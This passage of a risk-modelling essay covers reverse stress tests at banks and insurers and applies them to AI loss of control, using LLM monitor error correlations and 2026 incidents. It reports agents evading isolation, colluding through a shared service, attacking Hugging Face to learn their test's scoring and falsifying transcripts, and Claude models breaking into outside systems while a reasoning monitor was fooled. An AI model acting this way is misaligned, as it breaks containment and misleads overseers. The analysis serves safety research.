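A shock of four standard deviations, which should happen about once in 30,000 years, uses up only half the bank's capital. Two shocks of two standard deviations, each of which happens about once in 44 years, destroy the bank if they occur together. This combination is the design point, the most likely scenario in which the bank fails. A supervisor who tested one shock at a time would have passed the bank.

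In the last row, a larger rise in defaults with a smaller rise in withdrawals also breaks the bank, and this combination is 28% as likely as the design point. Hurlin and colleagues therefore recommend reporting a set of failing scenarios that are nearly as likely as the most likely one, because some of them may be very different from it. *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations* (2026) supports focusing on the most likely scenarios because shocks concentrate around them when losses are very high. It uses this pattern to generate scenarios more severe than any in the data.

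None of this gives the probability of failure. Hurlin and colleagues score a scenario by the chance of a joint shock at least as extreme. With two shocks the score is e^(−d²/2), or 1.8% for the design point in the example. The bank's actual chance of failing is about 0.18%, a tenth of that, because most of the shocks counted in the score, such as a large fall in defaults, would not make it fail.

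The design point can also stay the same while the chance of failure changes. If defaults and withdrawals have a correlation of 0.5, the most likely failing scenario is still two standard deviations of each, but the chance of failure rises from 0.18% to about 0.9%. Someone who saw only the scenario would miss this fivefold increase.

### A test of 110 European banks

In 2026 the European Central Bank (ECB) asked the 110 banks it supervises directly to imagine political events, such as wars or sanctions, that could lower their ratio of high-quality capital to risk-weighted assets by 300 basis points (three percentage points). The ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) reports that the median fall in EU banking sectors that lost capital over the past 15 to 20 years was about 225 to 250 basis points.

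The target of a reverse stress test needs to be defined carefully. Hurlin and colleagues built their model with the ECB's exercise in mind, but their formula lowers the capital ratio by 3% of its value, whereas the ECB's target is a fall of 3 percentage points. A ratio of 15% would fall to 14.55% under their formula and to 12% under the ECB's target. A search that used their formula would therefore stop at a much milder scenario.

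Each bank could combine up to five triggering events. Common choices included military conflict, broken supply chains, economic sanctions and cyberattacks, and about a quarter of the banks mentioned a conflict in the Middle East. The ECB asked for the scenario most relevant to each bank, which need not be the most likely one, so the results provide little evidence about how probable such a loss is.

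The exercise did find that many banks' models handled the link between solvency and liquidity poorly. A bank that loses capital often loses access to cash too, but several banks assumed a heavy loss of capital with no meaningful strain on their cash.

Some banks needed much larger shocks than others to reach the target. The ECB says that a bank that needs larger shocks may be unusually safe, or its model may not respond enough to bad news. The bank in the example above would have the second problem if its model left out the extra loss from selling loans. The design point would then be four standard deviations of each shock, and its score would fall from 1.8% to about one in nine million. A reverse test can find an interaction only if the model includes it.

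The banks' rescue plans also overlapped. In a crisis, 59% would cut or suspend dividends, 50% would reduce or stop new business, and 40% would sell assets. The ECB considers these plans reasonable for one bank but warns that they may work less well if many banks use them at once. No bank could have discovered this overlap from its own test, just as assessing reactors one at a time did not show that they would compete for the same crews.

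These are flaws in models and plans, and finding them doesn't show that a reverse test has ever saved a bank. Clearer evidence shows that ordinary tests can miss coming trouble. The FSA cautioned that the results of a round of EU-wide tests "are not forecasts". In July 2011 the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the next round. By October it was struggling to renew its short-term borrowing, partly because of its holdings of government debt, and the Belgian and French governments had to break it up. The test covered mainly capital and did not include a run on the bank's funding. Fifteen years later, many banks still had trouble modelling the same combination.

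### Insurance disaster scenarios

In May 2026 the PRA ran its Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test (DyGIST), which tested how insurers cope with several disasters in a row. According to the PRA's *Update on 2026 DyGIST*, participants were to represent more than 80% of the market it regulates. The events included a systemic cyberattack, a severe global downturn, an earthquake and a hurricane, according to Cueto's *London insurers face live PRA stress test*. KPMG's *PRA Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test* (2026) says that the live exercise took three weeks and insurers had to respond to the PRA's requests as events unfolded.

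This was a forward test, because the PRA chose the shocks. It still comes closer to Bales's argument about AI than most financial models do, because it made the same managers handle a second emergency during the first. To measure the interaction, the PRA would also need to see how comparable insurers handled each event alone. The Bank of England planned to publish overall findings later in 2026.

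Lloyd's, the London insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to estimate global economic losses from a set of hypothetical disasters, each at three levels of severity. In Lloyd's *Geopolitical conflict scenario*, the five-year loss ranges from $7.8 trillion at the lowest severity to $50 trillion at the highest, with a weighted average of $14.5 trillion. That average implies that the most severe version has a weight of at most 16%, with the rest on the two milder versions.

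In another scenario, described in CIR Magazine's *Lloyd’s tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of extreme weather events*, extreme weather causes crop failures, which lead to shortages of food and water and then to shifts in political alliances. The Insurer's *Lloyd’s “low-likelihood” systemic risk scenario pegs global extreme weather losses at $5trn* reports a global loss of $5 trillion over five years in this scenario.

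Adding $5 trillion to $14.5 trillion would not give the loss from both disasters. Shortages might make a war more damaging, in which case the sum is too low, but both disasters would also destroy some of the same output, which the sum counts twice. The published losses aren't enough to tell which effect is larger. Lloyd's *Research methodology* notes that these scenarios are separate from the Realistic Disaster Scenarios, which are mandatory for the firms that manage insurance syndicates at Lloyd's.

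### Working back from the loss of control over AI

For AI, the equivalent of a bank's failure could be losing the ability to correct AI systems. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The PRA's definition of failure, under which a bank can fail while it still has money, suggests that a company can also lose control of an AI system whose off switch still works, if nobody is willing to accept the consequences of using it.

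Suppose an electricity company uses an AI model to balance supply and demand. Its engineers discover that the model is behaving dangerously and want to take it offline, but they can't if doing so would black out a large city. An analyst working backwards from that point might identify three lesser failures, with probabilities invented for this example.

| Lesser failure | Chance that it is present |
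|---|---|
| Staff can no longer run the grid by hand | 20% |
| A cyberattack stops engineers from installing the backup model | 10% |
| The backup model has the same fault | 5% |

None of these failures is enough alone. If the staff can run the grid by hand, they don't need the backup. If they can't, either of the other two failures leaves the company unable to switch off the faulty model. If the failures are independent, lost manual skills coincide with a cyberattack 2% of the time and with a faulty backup 1% of the time. A search for the most plausible combination would therefore pick lost skills and a cyberattack.

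Now suppose that companies that cut staff also tend to buy both models from one developer. If the chance of a faulty backup is 15% when manual skills have gone, the probability of both failures occurring together is 3%, and that combination moves to the top of the list. The ranking depends on how closely the failures are linked.

The search is still useful because both dangerous combinations include the loss of manual skills, so keeping those skills would block both, whatever their probabilities. The company could check that staff still have the skills by running the grid without the model for a few hours on a quiet day. An analyst who assessed the three failures separately would find each one survivable and might see no reason to pay for the extra staff needed to maintain those skills.

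The analyst should test the emergency plans too, as the ECB did. Many companies might plan to switch to a second developer's model if their first one became unsafe. That could work for one company, but the second developer might not have enough computing power to serve them all at once. Finding this problem requires comparing companies' plans, which a regulator should do.

Plausibility is a poor guide if a misaligned AI system or a human attacker can choose when to strike. The search should then look for the failing combination that the attacker could most easily cause, even if it would rarely arise by chance. In the electricity example, that could mean the cyberattack, because an attacker can launch one but can't easily plant the same fault in two models.

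The search also covers only the failures on the analyst's list. If the company's engineers need the AI model itself to diagnose the fault, and nobody has written this down, the company will look safer than it is. Nor does the search show whether the company should expect to lose control once in ten years or once in ten thousand. To estimate that, the analyst would have to use one of the other methods to assign probabilities to the combinations of failures.

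### Whether AI rules require combined scenarios

The EU's Code is voluntary and gives developers of the most advanced models one way to comply with the AI Act. It lists four risks that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Measure 2.2 requires them to develop scenarios "for each identified systemic risk", but does not require a scenario in which two of the risks occur together.

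Other provisions do cover interactions. The Code lists "compounding or cascading" among the characteristics of systemic risks, meaning that a risk "can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions". Its glossary defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that might give rise to one "alone or in combination with other factors". A developer therefore has good reason to consider how weak security and a tendency to deceive, for example, could together lead to a loss of control, though these are combined causes of a single risk.

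Measure 4.1 goes further by requiring developers to explain how they decide whether each separate risk and "the overall systemic risk" are acceptable. A careful developer would have to consider how the risks affect one another. But the measure gives no method for doing this, and a developer might argue that the overall risk is acceptable because each separate risk is, a standard that the bank in the earlier example would meet.

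Measure 7.2 comes closest to a reverse stress test. Developers must explain why a model's risks are acceptable, then describe the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. Describing those conditions means starting from the failure of the safety argument and working back to its causes, but a developer could list separate conditions without considering how they combine.

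METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a model framework for developers who follow the Code, has the same gap between recognising interactions and testing them. It selects its four key risks partly for their "potential for cascading effects" but lists them one by one.

A regulator could close the gap by adapting the UK rule for banks. Developers would identify circumstances in which they could no longer correct their models, and senior managers would have to approve the results each year. The exercise would include at least one scenario for every pair of specified risks, which means only six pairs if there are four risks. The scenarios would still lack reliable probabilities, but they would show which safeguards a developer expects to rely on in more than one emergency at a time.

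## AI failures seen so far and what they can calibrate

Some of the missing probabilities could come from AI failures that have already happened. None was a catastrophe, but researchers have counted how often different AI systems make the same mistake, and the break-ins of 2026 show which safeguards failed together.

### How often language models are wrong together

Developers often use one language model to check another, or take a vote among several. Both methods give less protection when the models fail on the same cases.

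*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from rival companies, to pick the better of two answers.

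| Study | Models and task | What it counts | Observed | If errors were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 349 models, 12,032 questions | Same wrong answer when two models are both wrong | 42% | 13% |
| Kim and colleagues | 71 models, 14,042 questions | Same wrong answer when two models are both wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Kohli | 9 models, 1,000 pairs of sentences | All nine wrong | 5.1% | 0.004% |
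| Hossain and colleagues | 3 models, 400 pairs of answers | Two models both wrong | About 4.9% | About 0.6% |

The first two rows are the least useful for modelling barriers. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even models with nothing in common would probably pick the same wrong answer more often than chance. These rows also don't show how often two models get the same question wrong.

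Some questions are hard for everyone, which may partly explain the third row. Kohli tested this by sorting the pairs of sentences by how much the 100 people disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would achieve, or 14% with finer sorting. The sorting probably misses some of the difficulty, because a question can be easy for people and hard for every language model. All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong about 29 (9%) of them.

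The three models in the last row were each wrong about 8% of the time. When one misjudged a pair of answers, another had roughly a 60% chance of misjudging it too, so a second model would catch only about 40% of the first one's errors. This corresponds to a beta factor of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 in the reactor example.

Hossain and colleagues report that the models were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. That ratio depends heavily on how accurate the models are. If two models each err with probability q, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

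P(both wrong) / q² = 1 + ρ(1 − q) / q

The measured correlation of 0.56 gives a ratio of 7.4 when q is 8%. On a second set of questions, about safety, the same models had a correlation of 0.60 but were wrong 29% of the time, so the ratio is only 2.5. A ratio of 7.7 would be impossible there, because the two models would have to be wrong together more often than either is wrong at all. The correlation is therefore a better starting point than the ratio for applying a measurement from one task to another.

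The leading models' errors were almost uncorrelated (0.07) with those of small open models, which were wrong 34% of the time. If two monitors erred as these models did and an action needed approval from both, a pair of leading models would let through about 4.9% of bad actions. Pairing a leading model with a small one would reduce that to about 3.6%, but the small model would raise many more false alarms.

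*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives another reason to prefer vetoes to votes. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, because models that failed tended to choose the same wrong option. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so sending every disagreement to a lawyer would catch about nine in ten of the vote's errors.

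Shared errors can also add up to a harm that no single system causes. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were unrelated, though some of these applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job.

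It is unclear why the errors coincide. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, point to similar training data and architectures but don't measure their effect. Kim and colleagues found that errors coincided more among models from the same company, but also among accurate models from different companies. If that pattern continues, each new generation of monitors will miss fewer cases, but combining them will help less.

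### Which barriers failed in the Hugging Face break-in

Test questions can't show whether the other safeguards around a model fail together. The best-documented case is from July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) finds that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI meant to keep apart, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how their test was scored.

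| Barrier | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Separation between agents | Agents got around it through a shared software service |
| Block on internet access | Agents got around it through the same service |
| Safeguards on released models | OpenAI had turned them off to measure the models' full ability |
| Response to alarms | Staff saw earlier warning signs, but testing continued |
| The models' own restraint | Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway |

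The shared service explains the first two failures, so an analyst who treated the separation and the internet block as independent would have counted one weak point as two protections. The service doesn't explain the other three failures. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes the models' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages from other agents that led them away from their goals.

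At least two of these were not rare. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May. Some of the behaviour may also share an origin in training. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during training that contributed to the main model, and that this training had rewarded some of the cheating.

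The alarms failed for related reasons, and more of them would have done little good unless somebody had connected the earlier ones. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several alarms. In late May a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet. On June 27 an alert led staff to similar activity, and they advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 5 staff found a more serious intrusion. They made repairs and restarted testing two days later, and agents were back online by July 8. OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or what it meant.

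The incident also provides part of the evidence needed to measure an interaction between being stuck and having a channel to other agents. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. A channel between agents seems to have been most dangerous when the agents were stuck, but calculating an interaction contrast would also require knowing what stuck agents do without a channel.

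OpenAI could test this in a sealed environment by giving agents solvable or unsolvable tasks, with or without a way to communicate. Suppose the risks of an attempted break-out in the four combinations were 1%, 3%, 4% and 12%. About 400 trials of each combination would give an 80% chance of detecting the interaction. Each trial would need a separate group of agents, because agents that talk to one another aren't independent. This is a large experiment, but the July test launched tens of thousands of agents.

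OpenAI has measured the effect of one missing barrier, the instructions and software that surround its released models. In a test it built after the incident, adding them could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. METR can't confirm OpenAI's account of why the barriers failed, because their agreement excluded both how well the safeguards worked and how the behaviour arose in training.

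### One misconfiguration and four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into outside organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a seventh run, from January 2026, that the review had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

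The seven runs make up four incidents, but these are not independent evidence about containment. The same outside partner built all the tests, and in each one the instructions stated that the model had no internet access while a misconfiguration left the connection open. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

This cause explains how the models got out but not what they did next. One model stopped its attack when it realised its target was real, while another recognised a real company and carried on. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

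The most worrying link was between a model and a monitor. Mythos 5 kept reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. In a September assessment, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the incident. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed it because it accepted the same bad argument. An event tree would show the model's restraint and the monitor as separate barriers, but one mistake could defeat both. Monitors that block actions as they happen caught this behaviour.

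The overall rate of six in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, is probably low because the dangerous conditions seldom arose. When Anthropic recreated one of the scenarios, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. A forecaster who used the overall rate to estimate the risk per run at a company where those conditions were common could be wrong by a factor of thousands.

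The timing of the reports could also mislead a modeller. Anthropic's incidents began in January, but it disclosed them between July and September, after OpenAI's announcement had prompted it to search for incidents of its own. A Hawkes model fitted to the disclosure dates would wrongly imply that an incident at one company raises the rate of incidents at another.

### Turning near misses into accident probabilities

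To learn from near misses, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. The programme estimates how close an event at a US reactor came to damaging the core. An analyst takes the plant's event trees and fault trees, marks as failed whatever failed in the event, and gives everything that worked some chance of failing. The result is the probability of core damage given what went wrong. The NRC calls the event a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

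Suppose a plant loses outside power and one of its two backup generators fails to start. The second generator works, so the core is safe. That generator normally fails 1% of the time, and if it had failed, operators would have had a 90% chance of restoring power in time. If the generators fail independently, the probability of core damage given the first failure is 0.1%. But whatever stopped the first generator might also have stopped the second. If 10% of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables both (a beta factor of 10%), the second generator's chance of failing rises to 10.8% once the first has failed. The probability of core damage then rises to 1.1%, about eleven times the estimate that assumes independence.

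Some faults last for weeks without causing an accident. For these, the NRC calculates how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. If a broken pump raises the rate of core damage from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000 a year, and it stays broken for 30 days, the added chance of core damage over those 30 days is about one in 12,000.

An AI version could use the earlier event tree for a system that tries to escape by copying itself. If the monitor missed an attempt and the security team stopped it, the chance of escape was 20% on a normal day but 60% while criminals were attacking the developer's network. A database that recorded the escape attempt but not the criminals' attack would make the event look a third as dangerous as it was.

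An analyst could have used the same method six weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. By May 26, agents had found ways around both the separation and the internet block, and OpenAI was running its hacking tests without the safeguards used on its released models. Marking those barriers as failed would have shown that little was left to keep the agents from reaching an outside company except the models' restraint and the staff's response to alarms.

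Adding up the results for many near misses can count the same risk twice. In the escape example on a normal day, each attempt has a 2% chance of success. Suppose an analyst assigns a 2% chance to each attempt the monitor caught, because the monitor might have missed it, and a 20% chance to each attempt it missed. The average is 3.8%, nearly twice the true figure. The analyst could avoid this by counting only the risk from missed attempts, or by assigning 2% to every attempt.

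These calculations would need an AI incident database that records which safeguards were active, which of them the event tested, the order in which they failed, and which models or services they shared. The database would also need to count similar runs in which nothing went wrong. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish the conditions of an incident, the active safeguards and any cause in training, work that METR says could take weeks or months. For the Hugging Face incident alone, METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in computing credits, and it relied on AI agents whose analysis it calls often unreliable.

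The database would also have to let analysts reclassify incidents. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behaviour misaligned. If an analyst had filed the events under "misconfiguration" in July and never revised the entry, a later study would have undercounted alignment failures.

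### Questions that more data of the same kind cannot answer

A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it. The joint probability of two failures isn't identifiable from their separate rates, and the same is true of borrowers' defaults. If each failure happens in 10% of years, both could happen in the same year in anywhere from 0% to 10% of years, however precisely researchers measure each rate.

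The interaction contrast has a similar problem if nobody has observed the two factors together. Suppose researchers know for certain that the risk is 1% with neither factor, 3% with the first alone and 4% with the second alone. Their estimate of the risk with both factors then depends entirely on their assumptions about how the two combine.

| Assumption | Risk with both factors | Interaction contrast |
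|---|---|---|
| Each factor opens a separate, independent route | 5.94% | −0.06 points |
| The increases in risk add | 6% | 0 |
| The odds multiply | 11.3% | +5.3 points |
| The risks multiply | 12% | +6 points |
| Together the factors always cross a threshold for collapse | 100% | +94 points |

All five assumptions fit the observations perfectly, and a million more observations of one factor at a time would not help researchers choose between them. Even if researchers assume that adding a factor never lowers the risk, the combined risk could be anywhere from 4% to 100%. One example of a combination nobody has observed is a war between great powers in a world that relies on AI agents.

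Observing both failures once would not show why they came together. In the earlier ten-year example, contagion and a shared hidden flaw gave the same 12.8% chance that an AI system escapes and the agency meant to contain it breaks down. If the escape happens after two years and the breakdown a year later, that history is only 1.2 times as likely under the shared flaw as under contagion. Someone who began undecided between the two explanations would raise the probability of a shared flaw from 50% to 55%.

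Many AI agents leave a written record of their reasoning, a kind of evidence that bank failures lack. METR could trace agents that read messages about the attack and then joined it, which is direct evidence of contagion. But about 95% of the agents involved ran on the same model, so they also shared whatever flaw made them willing to join. Written reasoning can also mislead, and Anthropic says it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

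### What a record without catastrophes can show

The absence of a catastrophe so far sets only a loose limit on the risk. If each trial independently has a probability p of catastrophe, the chance of getting through ten trials safely is (1 − p)¹⁰. This is 5% when p is about 26%, so that is the upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, after ten safe trials. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 safe trials.

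The limit is even looser for a combination of factors. If both factors were present in only one of the ten trials, the record is compatible with a 95% risk when they coincide. The trials also may not be independent. If a single hidden condition determined all ten outcomes, they count as one trial, and the limit is again 95%. Years in which AI systems were too weak to cause a catastrophe barely count as trials.

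Also, no history that people can read includes a catastrophe that killed everyone, however high the risk was. Suppose the risk per trial is equally likely to be 1% or 26%. The chance of surviving ten trials is 90% at the lower risk and 5% at the higher. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, surviving all ten makes the lower risk 95% likely. But one could argue that people were bound to find themselves alive whichever risk was real, so survival is no evidence and the odds remain even.

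The dispute matters less for catastrophes that leave plenty of survivors, as most of those in the surveys would. But a milder version of it affects incident records. When Anthropic contacted the organisations that its models had broken into, the first two it reached had not noticed. In the Hugging Face case, METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, all in small tests, and it couldn't rule out subtler changes. The known incidents may therefore be mostly those in which AI systems made little effort to hide their actions.

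### Whether to include a term that nobody can measure

With so little data, a modeller might prefer to leave interactions out, because guesses can give a cross-impact matrix false precision. The NRC is similarly cautious when it leaves out links between a reactor's systems that its data can't support.

The usual reply is that leaving out an interaction term sets it to exactly zero, which is also a guess. A modeller who leaves it out to avoid guessing may not notice this. The effect on the combined risk depends on the equation. In the example with risks of 1%, 3% and 4%, leaving out the interaction gives a combined risk of 6% if the model adds risks and 12% if it multiplies them.

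This reply is right, but it doesn't show that any guess is better than none. If the true contrast is 1 percentage point, a guess of 6 is off by 5 points, while a guess of zero is off by only 1. A guess improves on zero only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the true size. Experts who can't say whether two AI risks make each other better or worse are unlikely to meet that standard.

The evidence contradicts the assumption that two leading language models are independent monitors. A correlation of 0.5 would be a better default than zero until someone tests the monitors in question. For war and loss of control, no data rule out either zero or a large effect, so the modeller should try a range of values and see whether the decision changes.

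If the contrast in the example could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 6 points, then removing the second factor when the first is present lowers the risk by between 3 and 9 points. A programme that removes the second factor is worth funding whatever the contrast's true value if a 3-point reduction would justify its cost. If only a 5-point reduction would justify it, the decision depends on the contrast, which has not been measured, and a government would have good reason to pay for experiments on smaller failures in which both factors are present.
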